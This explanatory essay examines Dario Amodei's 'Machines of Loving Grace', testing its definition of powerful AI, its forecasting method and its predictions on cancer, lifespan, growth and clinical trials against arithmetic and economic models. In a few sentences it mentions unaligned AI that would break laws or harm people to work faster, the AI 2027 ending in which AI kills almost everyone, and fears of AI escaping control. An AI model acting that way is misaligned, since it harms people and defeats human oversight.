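# Writing Optimistic AI Scenarios: Lessons from Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

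## The essay and the question it asks

*Machines of Loving Grace* is a long essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes how the world might change for the better in the five to ten years after very capable AI arrives. He published it on his website in October 2024 and took the title from a poem by Richard Brautigan. Anthropic builds large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and also studies their dangers. Amodei begins by saying that this research has led people to think, wrongly, that he is a pessimist.

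Amodei writes for general readers and has in mind those who find most talk of radical AI futures too much like science fiction. He explains technical terms and keeps his asides for the footnotes. He also addresses specialists, hoping that a group of experts in biology, economics and international relations will use his essay as a starting prompt for a better-informed version. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had wanted to supply "something inspiring to fight for". He thought that both accelerationists, who want faster AI development, and safety advocates had oddly failed to do this.

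The essay covers five areas: biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Amodei chose them because they bear most directly on the quality of human life, and he leaves out robotics, manufacturing and energy. The best-known prediction is the "compressed 21st century", in which biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience, calls himself an informed amateur on development, and claims no expertise in international relations. His confidence falls in roughly the same order. He opens the part on peace by supposing that things have gone well with health and poverty, and the part on work by supposing that they have gone well with peace too.

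### Two assumptions

The whole essay depends on two suppositions. One is that powerful AI exists. Amodei thought in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026 and could also take much longer, and he then put the question aside, assumed an arrival reasonably soon, and counted his five to ten years from there. (In January 2026 he still placed it a year or two away at the soonest.)

The essay's other assumption is that people have dealt with the risks. Amodei never sets this out as formally as the first. He implies it in his opening phrase about everything going right and in an aside about legal and social limits on what AI can do. He writes that an aligned AI, meaning one whose goals match what people want from it, would not break laws or harm anyone to get results faster, and that if the AI is unaligned "we're back to talking about risks". He did not state the assumption plainly until the 2026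 essay, where he wrote that he had earlier imagined a civilization "where the risks had been addressed".

The essay's assumption about risk covers AI systems that turn against people, but not people who use AI against one another. That second danger is prominent in the fourth part, on peace and governance. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it could also give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI and offers its benefits to countries that join. Anyone writing a similar scenario would do well to list the dangers it sets aside, so that readers do not expect a world without AI risk.

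The second assumption is also demanding. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies slow their most advanced research because of signs that the technology might get out of control (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*). He acknowledged that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models. His proposal suggests that he does not think the risks are already under control.

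### What counts as powerful AI

Amodei dislikes the common term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise and weighed down with hype. By powerful AI he means a model, probably similar in form to today's language models, with six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
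2. It can do whatever a person working remotely can do with text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. That includes ordering materials and directing experiments, and it does all this better than the most capable humans.
3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and carry it through alone, asking questions when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
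5. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, and the model takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Slow software or the slow physical world may still hold it up.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups of them specially trained for particular jobs.

His summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

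Amodei's definition of powerful AI has to come before his predictions because it sets the starting point for claims such as "within ten years". It also answers an objection that would otherwise recur throughout the essay. Powerful AI, as he defines it, not only analyses data but also designs and runs experiments, by controlling lab robots or by telling people what to do, much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. This is his reply to the many biologists who think of AI as software for analysing data and doubt that it can do much for a field whose data are poor. A sceptic can still doubt that anyone will build such a system, but the definition makes clear that this is a doubt about the premise.

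The fourth and fifth properties, by contrast, limit what powerful AI can do. It has no body and has to wait for the physical world, so cells grow no faster after it arrives than before. Amodei's list of limiting factors starts from that fact.

The definition does not favour hope, which is a good sign. In 2026 Amodei repeated it in full at the start of an essay about danger, explaining that a discussion of risks should begin as the discussion of benefits had, by being precise about the level of AI in question. He asked the reader to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and to consider them as a national security adviser would. The resulting picture is frightening, though the premise is the same as in the hopeful essay.

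The definition still has weaknesses. Its standard is inconsistent, since the first property requires superiority in "most relevant fields", while the second requires more skill than the best humans at anything a person can do through a computer. Amodei also doesn't propose a test, so two careful readers could disagree about the year in which powerful AI arrives and his timeline begins. And the definition is so strong that it already contains a good part of the conclusion. If there are millions of tireless researchers, each better than a Nobel laureate, it follows almost immediately that science will speed up, though not by how much.

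### Scenario and forecast

A forecaster says how likely something is. The writer of a conditional scenario says what would follow if certain assumptions held, and leaves open how likely the assumptions are. The relation between the two fits on a line:

P(good world) = P(powerful AI) × P(risks contained, given powerful AI) × P(good world, given both)

A forecast of the good world needs all three factors on the right side of the equation. Amodei's essay is about the last one, so someone who thinks powerful AI is a century away, or who expects it to escape human control, can still accept everything he writes about medicine.

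This makes the essay easier to discuss but harder to refute. If powerful AI never comes, or comes and goes badly, Amodei's predictions will remain untested. They are hardest to refute when the condition is as loose as "everything goes right", because any disappointment can then count as something that went wrong. He mostly avoids this problem in biology, where he commits to a number of years, given capable and aligned AI. Slow experiments or clinical trials could prove him wrong. He is less strict later in the essay. He calls rapid growth in poor countries "a dream scenario", says some of the ideas about governance "may be unrealistically utopian", and admits near the end that he does not know whether the world he has described is realistic. The essay therefore mixes predictions, goals and hopes, and it is worth checking which of these a sentence expresses before quoting it.

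Two other well-known pieces are examples of what Amodei could have written instead. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity*, a much shorter essay that opens by claiming that the takeoff towards superintelligence has already started. Altman offers few estimates beyond loose guesses, such as systems that reach novel insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027. His most exact figures are for the electricity and water that one ChatGPT query uses. He also treats alignment, which Amodei assumes, as the first step still to take.

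In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) went to the other extreme and told a story under dated headings, with an invented company, figures for its spending and computing power, and two endings. They called it their best guess and said they aimed for predictive accuracy. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

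The work on *AI 2027*'s hopeful ending shows a limit of Amodei's method. The team first wrote a bleak ending, in which AI kills almost everyone, and then asked what success would look like from roughly the same starting point. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, said in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk, that they tried for a while to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment during a pause of two or three months. They could not make it believable, because a longer pause needed political assumptions they found too generous. They learned something from this failure about how narrow the path to a good outcome was. Amodei cannot learn this from his essay, because his story begins after the dangerous period is over.

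### The price of detail

Amodei is deliberately specific in his essay because he thinks a concrete picture advances discussion more than an abstract, heavily hedged one. He hopes to capture the flavour of what will happen even if most details turn out wrong. Lifland defended *AI 2027* to AXRP on similar grounds. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give other people something to dispute and build on, even when each is improbable. He recalled putting a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% on the particular goals his team gave its fictional AIs.

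He also pointed out that cautious writers can make a story improbable by choosing the most likely outcome at every step. If a wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who works this way will leave it out every month, and the finished story will be calmer than any real stretch of years is likely to be.

However, each detail a writer adds to a scenario either lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, because two events can never be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Readers often feel that added detail makes a story more likely. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the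 Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A different group estimated the chance that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which keeps a few high guesses from dominating) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the two events together.

The gap was smaller for a second pair of questions. The forecasters gave a 0.22% probability that American oil consumption would fall by 30%, and a 0.36% probability that it would fall by 30% and oil prices would rise dramatically. In both pairs, the added event could cause the other. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher probability then raises their estimate for the two together.

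Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may simply have reminded the second group of a danger that the first had overlooked, which would make the result a failure of imagination. But people make the same mistake when they see both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, and 65% gave the higher figure for the second. The error rate fell to 31% among students who first estimated the share of men over 55, to 25% when the question was about "how many of the 100 participants", and to 11% with both changes.

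Those last numbers are encouraging for scenario writers because the remedy is simple. Writers can estimate each part separately and think in counts, asking in how many of 100 worlds with safe, powerful AI most cancer disappears within ten years, and in how many democracy also spreads. Amodei hardly ever does this. He relies on phrases such as "a good chance" without giving a number.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stirring the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of judging probability. A plan can fail in many ways, each unlikely and few worth telling, while a plan that succeeds is a single chain of plausible steps and makes a good story. An optimistic scenario is that kind of story, so the warning applies especially to it. *Burdensome Details*, a post that draws on this research, advises readers to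 stop at every specific in a futurist's story and ask where it came from.

If each of Amodei's five areas had a 70% chance of turning out as he describes (a number invented for illustration), and the five were independent, the chance that all five did would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance that at least three did would be about 84%. Amodei's hope of getting the flavour right is closer to the claim that at least three will, but a reader who pictures one complete future has accepted the claim that all five will.

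Assuming the five areas are independent makes the estimate too low, because the same AI would be at work in all of them, and Amodei expects better health to raise economic growth and better lives to help democracy. If the areas always succeeded or failed together, the chance of all five succeeding would be 70%. With the links he describes, it would be somewhere between 17% and 70%. A forecast would still have to multiply that figure by the probability that powerful AI arrives and that people contain its risks.

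## Estimating how much AI would speed up each field

A writer who assumes that safe, powerful AI exists still has to estimate how fast it would improve life. Amodei has a method for this that the writer could apply to fields he never mentions. He rules out the two extreme answers, asks how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and lists what else would slow it down.

Amodei disagrees with two extreme predictions. The first is that AI will transform the world within seconds or days, as each system builds a smarter one and the smartest solves every open problem. He objects that somebody still has to build the hardware and run the experiments. For the same reason, he expects AI's help in creating better AI to matter less than people imagine. The second prediction is that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, because a shortage of data or the slowness of society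 already limits progress. Amodei doesn't think this view is crazy, and he notes that Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias have raised it as a serious concern. But he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much sooner, especially if they could act as well as analyse.

That still leaves everything from slightly faster to a thousand times faster, so most of the work lies in the other steps.

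### Returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to output when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei asks the same question about intelligence. The returns to intelligence on a task are how much faster or better the task would go with more intelligence and no other changes. These returns are low when something else the task needs is scarce, and he names five such limiting factors.

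| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another | Laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little data to choose between them | Better instruments, such as a bigger accelerator |
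| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Sometimes a new tool, though chaos itself remains |
| Constraints from humans | Regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight | Better institutions, or new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Complexity is the least obvious of these. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about ten days.

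Amodei expects these factors to limit AI heavily at first and less over time, because AI can help find ways around most of them. He says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order. Human constraints may be slow to ease. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei complained that AI could go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act.

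The speedup from AI also varies within science. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *AI in Science*, contrast biology, which is rich in data, with physics, which has few anomalies for a new theory to explain. They also find that AI helps more at the design stage of research than at the stage of thinking up questions. A single estimate for all of science would miss these differences.

### The biology estimate

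Biology seems at first like a hard field for AI to speed up. Growing cells can take weeks, and an animal study can take months. Data are plentiful but ambiguous, partly because so many processes in the body affect one another.

Amodei gets around this by asking where progress in biology comes from. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them precisely. His examples include genome sequencing, CRISPR for editing genes, and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining light on it. Such tools help researchers deal with biology's complexity and give them better data, so developing them faster would ease two of the factors that hold biology back.

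He then argues that the scarce ingredient in these discoveries is skill, and gives three signs of it:

- A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests ability more than random search.
- Many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general.
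- The successful projects are often scrappy afterthoughts, without massive funding.

These questions are worth asking about any field, but the answers are weaker evidence than they look. A scientist with one famous discovery attracts money and good students, which would also produce repeat winners. Scrappy projects that failed leave few traces, so nobody knows how many there were for each success. Amodei also mentions discoveries that the scientific community took years to support, such as mRNA vaccines. That delay looks more like a human constraint than a shortage of intelligence, since the inventor already had the idea.

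We can also check these estimates against history. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, points out that economic models typically predict more growth from more researchers, and that the number of researchers has already risen a great deal. Amodei could reply that he is talking about better researchers as well as more of them.

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make major discoveries come at least ten times as fast. At ten times the usual rate, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century."

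But the multiplication also assumes that the rest of progress speeds up as much as major discoveries do. If major discoveries drove half of progress and only that half sped up tenfold, the total rate would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5 times the old one, and ten years would bring 55 years of progress instead of 100. Amodei supports the assumption by claiming that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows from" these discoveries. He offers little direct support for this claim, though he could also argue that powerful AI would speed up the routine work.

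Even 5.5 is a generous estimate, because it holds only if the slow half never delays the fast half. If every advance needed equal amounts of both kinds of work, one after the other, the speed-up would be only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8.

The final step uses the rate to describe the future. It is hard to say what powerful AI could do in a decade, so Amodei asks what human biologists would do in a century without AI. A writer can approach that question by looking back at the 20th century, extending trends (as he does for cancer and lifespan), or imagining what he calls "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts". CAR-T is a treatment in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a disease.

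Counting in human years also helps if discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The economist Benjamin Jones raises this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), which opens with Amodei's words on returns to intelligence. If he is right, a burst of AI progress would achieve more at the start than later. But human biologists would have met the same harder problems during their own century, so the conversion can still hold. However, someone first has to predict what human biologists would achieve in that century.

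### Why not a century in one year?

Amodei asks why the speedup should be 10 times and not 100. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because too much would have to go right the first time, from animal experiments to the design of microscopes. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, or 100 to 200 times the normal rate. So he objects more to the short time span than to the rate. He thinks experiments unavoidably take time and that researchers have to repeat them some minimum number of times, however intelligent they are.

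A simple formula, which is not in the essay, illustrates how tight this limit can be. Suppose that nobody can shorten a share w of the time a project takes, and that AI does the rest k times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

With k = 100, the top of Amodei's range for the speed of powerful AI, the project goes 9.2 times faster if w is 0.1 and 3.3 times faster if w is 0.3 (both values of w are invented for illustration). A ten-year project with three years of unavoidable waiting would still take slightly more than three years, and even infinitely fast AI would save less than another month. To reach a tenfold speed-up with k = 100, the waiting can take up no more than about 9% of the original time.

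Amodei answers that many projects can run in parallel. If powerful AI started a thousand of these ten-year projects at once, all of them could finish soon after the third year, and the number of discoveries per year could rise by far more than a factor of 3.3. He believes hundreds of major discoveries remain to be made and that many of them, perhaps most, do not depend on one another. He also expects AI to choose better experiments, so that researchers learn more from each round.

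Running projects in parallel doesn't save time when each one needs the result of the previous one. If w is 0.3, ten years have room for three such projects in a row, which would have taken human researchers 30 years. If w is 0.1, there is room for nine, which would have taken them 90 years, close to Amodei's century. With w at 0.3, a decade could therefore produce a century's worth of separate discoveries but only 30 years' worth of discoveries that depend on earlier ones. Parallel projects also need laboratories, animals and technicians, which more copies of an AI don't directly supply.

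Slow experiments may even limit the major discoveries on which the whole estimate depends. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's essay, focuses on the speed of experiments and the complexity of biological systems. It argues that progress on both is the key to building broadly useful AI models of cells and molecules, which would make tools like CRISPR much easier to invent. If so, skill is not the only thing that limits the invention of new tools.

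### Weak links

Benjamin Jones has turned Amodei's question into a model. He treats research as a set of tasks and asks what share of them AI can do, how productive it is at those tasks, and how much a slow task holds up the rest. Amdahl's law, from computer science, is a special case of this model, and the waiting-time formula above is an example of that law.

In his main illustration, machines account for a third of research spending, and the bottlenecks are about as strong as an earlier study found in the median scientific field. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would go only 2.25 times faster. If infinitely capable AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that human researchers do now, research would go at most 4 times faster, and if it took over 90% of them, 225 times. To reach Amodei's tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over roughly half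 of the human tasks, however capable it is. If it took over 80% of them, a tenfold gain in the productivity of machines would be about enough.

This supports Amodei if powerful AI can do or direct nearly everything biologists do, but counts against him if people must still do much of the work. Either way, the share of tasks AI can take over is the number to estimate, and Jones expects it to differ greatly between fields. He thinks progress could become enormously faster in pure mathematics and software, where almost all the work is thinking, but may speed up only modestly in drug development and particle physics.

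He also suggests a quick test for bottlenecks: ask whether progress exploded when some important task became vastly easier. Computing is the obvious case. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes another economist, Charles Jones, who observes that the computer on an ordinary desk now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive.

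Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call tasks "weak links" when each is essential and the scarcest one limits total output. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, total output would grow by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and is below 1 when there are weak links. If σ is 1/2, the factor is simply 1/(1 − s), which is the waiting-time formula with infinitely fast AI and w = 1 − s. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would make the country only about 2% richer. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would add 50%. With their preferred σ of 0.3, it would add less than a fifth.

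Those results assume a fixed set of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation spreads and speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation in American business, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. They call their figures preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks industries had automated, a method they describe as a "heroic measurement".

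Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links. But people can accept weak links and still expect very different futures. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti do, and so forecasts at least 30% growth by 2040, against 13% in their fastest scenario. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another growth model, in which an explosion is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth can accelerate, but only after the vast majority of weak links are automated. The remaining dispute is over how quickly AI will take over the last tasks. Amodei partly settles this by definition for work at a computer, and leaves it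 open for all other work.

### From neuroscience to work

The method applies to neuroscience almost unchanged, since a few tools drive progress there too. Amodei sees an extra advantage in that researchers can study artificial neural networks much more easily than animal brains, and he mentions a mechanism that they found in AI systems before others found it in mice. The human baseline is less certain, though. His prediction that AI could cure or prevent most mental illness within 5 to 10 years relies on a guess that people would take 100 years without it, and he says he is no expert in psychiatric disease. He thinks most mental illness "can probably be cured", but is very uncertain about conditions such as psychopathy that may come from the structure of the brain.

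Amodei no longer derives a rate of progress when he discusses poverty. An economy depends on governments, corruption and people's trust in new treatments, and he suspects that it is also complex in the way a chaotic system is. He still thinks that making good economic decisions has high returns to intelligence, but he now argues from precedents, namely the eradication of smallpox and the rapid growth of several East Asian countries. He is most optimistic about distributing medical advances, because a central campaign can carry out much of the distribution. He is "hopeful, though not confident" about economic growth, and the figure he gives for it is a goal.

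The method also fails in politics, but for a different reason. Unlike a tumour, a hostile government may have its own AI. Intelligence can be extremely useful to both sides without changing the balance between them, so an estimate of how much it helps does not predict the winner. Amodei therefore asks who should lead in powerful AI rather than how fast progress will be, and calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

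Amodei gives no estimate for work and meaning, because there is no task to speed up. He asks how people will live and earn money once AI can do almost everything, and expects societies to settle this gradually, in ways nobody can plan. He isn't necessarily more pessimistic about this than about the other areas, but he finds the question fuzzier, and his section on it is short because he lacks clear answers.

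Amodei has not always made these distinctions in public. In a clip that circulated in November 2026, and that Reece (2026) transcribed in *Disease relics*, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and that he thought this would take less than a decade. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) traced the remark to a video for investors in Anthropic's planned share sale, and pointed out that the 2024 essay had set different goals for the four and had counted its timeline only from the arrival of powerful AI.

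## Checking the predictions against arithmetic and evidence

Amodei warns that he used no rigorous method to make his list of what a compressed 21st century would bring, and that he will almost certainly be wrong about details. Three of the predictions, on cancer, lifespan and growth in poor countries, contain enough figures to check with simple arithmetic, and none of the results quite matches what he states.

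### Cancer

Amodei writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for the last few decades, so human science is already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. He then suggests that both deaths and new cases could fall by 95% or more.

A death rate that falls by 2% a year drops to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, of its starting level after a century. Most people would accept that 87% reduction as "most cancer". A 95% reduction takes about 148 years at the same pace and would leave less than half as many deaths, 5 out of every 100 instead of 13. If AI delivers only 50 years of progress, the lower end of Amodei's range, the trend gives a 64% reduction.

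His 2% is also a little high, at least for the United States. UTMB's *Cancer in the US* cites an American Cancer Society report that death rates fell by about 1.5% a year over the past decade. At that pace, they would fall by 78% in a century, and a 95% reduction would take almost 200 years. Slashdot's *The Medical Revolutions That Prevented Millions of Cancer Deaths*, which excerpts an article from Vox, puts the whole decline since 1991 at about a third, or little more than 1% a year. It also names anti-smoking policy as the biggest single lifesaver. Better laboratory science would not have sped up the decline in smoking much, and the gain from that decline can't be repeated.

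A trend in deaths also can't support a prediction about new cases, because better treatment lowers deaths without changing the number of new cases. Amodei's 95% figure depends on treatments that would bring faster progress than the trend, such as drugs that stop a cancer at its earliest stage. He may be right about these treatments, but the historical figures are not evidence that he is.

### Lifespan

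Amodei's boldest medical prediction is that the human lifespan will double to 150 years. He calls this "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 years to about 75.

Life expectancy is an average, and early deaths lower it sharply. Suppose a third of newborns die at age 2 and everyone else dies at 60. Life expectancy is then about 41. If doctors prevent all the early deaths, it rises to 60, although no adult lives longer. Much of the real increase came from preventing early deaths. *Food and Age*, a review article, reports that many children in developed countries died before age 10 early in the 20th century, mostly from infections. More than 95% of infants born in those countries today will reach 50, so preventing early deaths can add little more to life expectancy there.

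Amodei acknowledges that the last century's progress came from preventing "mostly childhood" deaths and that slowing ageing will need different methods. He answers in a footnote that smooth trends always consist of very different components, and that human science would probably find some way to continue this one.

But his trend leads to 150 only if life expectancy doubles. It rose by 35 years in a century, and another 35 would take it from 75 to 110. The historical pattern seems closer to a steady gain in years than to repeated doubling. *Food and Age* reports that the highest life expectancy in the world has risen by about three months a year for 160 years, or 25 years per century.

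Even that pace may be over. In October 2024, the same month as Amodei's essay, the demographer Jay Olshansky and three colleagues published *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* in the journal Nature Aging. They looked at eight countries with very high life expectancy, along with Hong Kong and the United States, to see whether any had kept up "radical life extension", defined as a gain of about 0.3 years per year. They found that improvements had slowed markedly since 1990. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity site Lifespan.io, summarises the study and collects replies to it.

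They estimated that, on average, 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born recently in these places would live to 100. Hong Kong had the highest figures, at 12.8% and 4.4%. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* gives 3.1% and 1.3% for the United States. Further gains get harder. To raise women's life expectancy from 88 to 89, a country would have to cut death rates from all causes by 20.3%. A life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most major causes of death.

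That last finding fits Amodei's scenario well. He predicts the defeat of most major diseases, and if he is right about all of them, life expectancy might reach the roughly 110 years that simple addition gives. The other 40 years needed to reach his 150 would have to come from slowing ageing.

Other researchers accepted the data but objected to the title. Aubrey de Grey, who works on reversing ageing, replied that the study shows only that large gains need a breakthrough against ageing, and gives no reason to call such a breakthrough implausible. Olshansky's team itself wrote that the limits "are not brick walls". The biologist Steven Austad, who bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone then alive would reach 150, praised the paper but stood by his bet, because both men had always agreed that he would need a breakthrough to win.

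The study is therefore weak evidence against a scenario that assumes such breakthroughs, but it does undermine Amodei's claim that doubling the human lifespan is "on trend". His better arguments are that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% and that some turtles live for 200 years. These show that longer lives are biologically possible, though not that people can have them within ten years. He also concedes in a footnote that it may be impossible to tell within 5 to 10 years whether the doubling has happened. A 60-year-old who takes a successful drug in 2035 would not turn 150 until 2125.

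### Growth in poor countries

In Amodei's "dream scenario," the economies of developing countries grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that sub-Saharan Africa would then reach China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years, and that much of the rest of the developing world would pass the current US level.

Growth of 20% a year for ten years multiplies income by 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2. Sub-Saharan Africa would go from Amodei's starting figure of $2,000 per person to about $12,400, close to China's roughly $13,000. After five years it would be at only about $5,000. But he writes about growth in total GDP, and the region's population is growing too. If the population grows by 2.5% a year, income per person reaches only about $9,700 after ten years.

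The claim about overtaking America is further from correct. Amodei puts American income at $75,000 per person, and a country has to start above $12,100 to pass that in ten years. Most developing countries start far below. On World Bank figures for 2024, income per person would rise from about $2,700 to $16,700 in India and from about $10,300 to $64,000 in Brazil. Both countries would be transformed but still poorer than the United States is today. The same data put American income at about $85,000 and sub-Saharan Africa's closer to $1,500, so the gap is wider than in the essay.

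The claim is more plausible if incomes are adjusted for local prices, because many middle-income countries then start above the threshold. But Amodei's figures of $2,000 and $75,000 are unadjusted, and the starting point and the result must be measured the same way.

The growth Amodei cites as precedent is also only half his 20% goal. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century, and ten years of that would raise an income of $2,000 to about $5,200. Even at 20%, sub-Saharan Africa would need about 20 years to reach $75,000. Amodei does say that poorer countries "won't fully catch up" at first. But in the same passage he hopes the developing world can at least surpass where rich countries are now, while on his numbers its poorest region would have about a sixth of American income after ten years.

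### Can clinical trials keep up?

New treatments must be tested in people, and Amodei expects this to take about a year per drug. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. When a treatment works very well, approval is faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

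After Amodei repeated the one-year figure in a 2026 interview, Ruxandra Teslo, a co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, published a rebuttal, *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). Teslo separates a trial's chance of success from the time it takes. AI may raise the chance of success, which is now about 10% for a drug entering trials, without making trials faster. Researchers still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the outcome they want to measure.

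Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Good predictions about which osteoporosis drugs will work have not made the trials quick or cheap. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for the disease, and 83.7% of its final-stage trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. But fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

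However, Amodei's argument is about how large a drug's effect is, which is different from how likely the drug is to work at all. A standard formula shows why this matters. In a trial with two equal groups that counts events such as fractures or deaths, the number of events needed is roughly

events = 31 / (ln h)²

where h is the rate of events with the drug divided by the rate without it. (The 31 assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.) A drug that cuts fractures by 30% needs about 250 events. One that cuts them by 80% needs about 12, so its trial could be about a twentieth of the size or much shorter. Osteoporosis shows that reliable drugs can have slow trials, but a spectacular drug might not.

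Teslo's objection is stronger for side effects that take years to appear, and for diseases that progress slowly whatever the treatment. Ageing is the extreme case, because a trial of a drug meant to help 50-year-olds live past 100 would have few deaths in either group for decades. She and Amodei agree that the remedy is to find early biological signs that predict the later outcome. But she warns that approving such a sign can also be slow, because qualifying bone density for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, and the science didn't cause the delay.

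Amodei has since moved some way towards her position. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through regulation in America or Europe, and that AI will "jam or overload this system" unless governments reform it. He proposes that regulators prepare to accept AI predictions of toxicity and simulated control groups. This makes the 2024 essay's assumption of short trials much more visible. A decade has room for several rounds of learning from failure if trials take one year, but only one round if they take 7 to 8. At that length, a drug that enters trials in the fourth year will not finish them within the decade.

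Approval does not guarantee that people will use a treatment, either. Amodei thinks medicine has an unusually good record of adoption, and expects perhaps half of AI's health benefits to reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He worries about people who refuse new technology but suspects the problem will fade. Measles, which has had an effective vaccine for decades, gives some support to both the hope and the worry. AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker*, a website that follows the essay's predictions, links to a UN report from November 2026 that measles deaths were at a historic low, while the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles-free status.

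### Research or broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute the more basic idea that AI will improve the world mainly through research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they cite Amodei's essay as an example of this view and argue that most of the value will come from automating ordinary work.

They estimate that research and development (R&D) added about 0.4 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, about a fifth of the 1.9% total. More machines and buildings per worker accounted for around half, and better management and the spread of know-how for much of the rest. These figures allow a rough check on Amodei's tenfold estimate. If the contribution of R&D rose tenfold and nothing else changed, productivity would grow by 10 × 0.4 + 1.5, or 5.5% a year. That would be extraordinary for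 the United States, but far below 20%.

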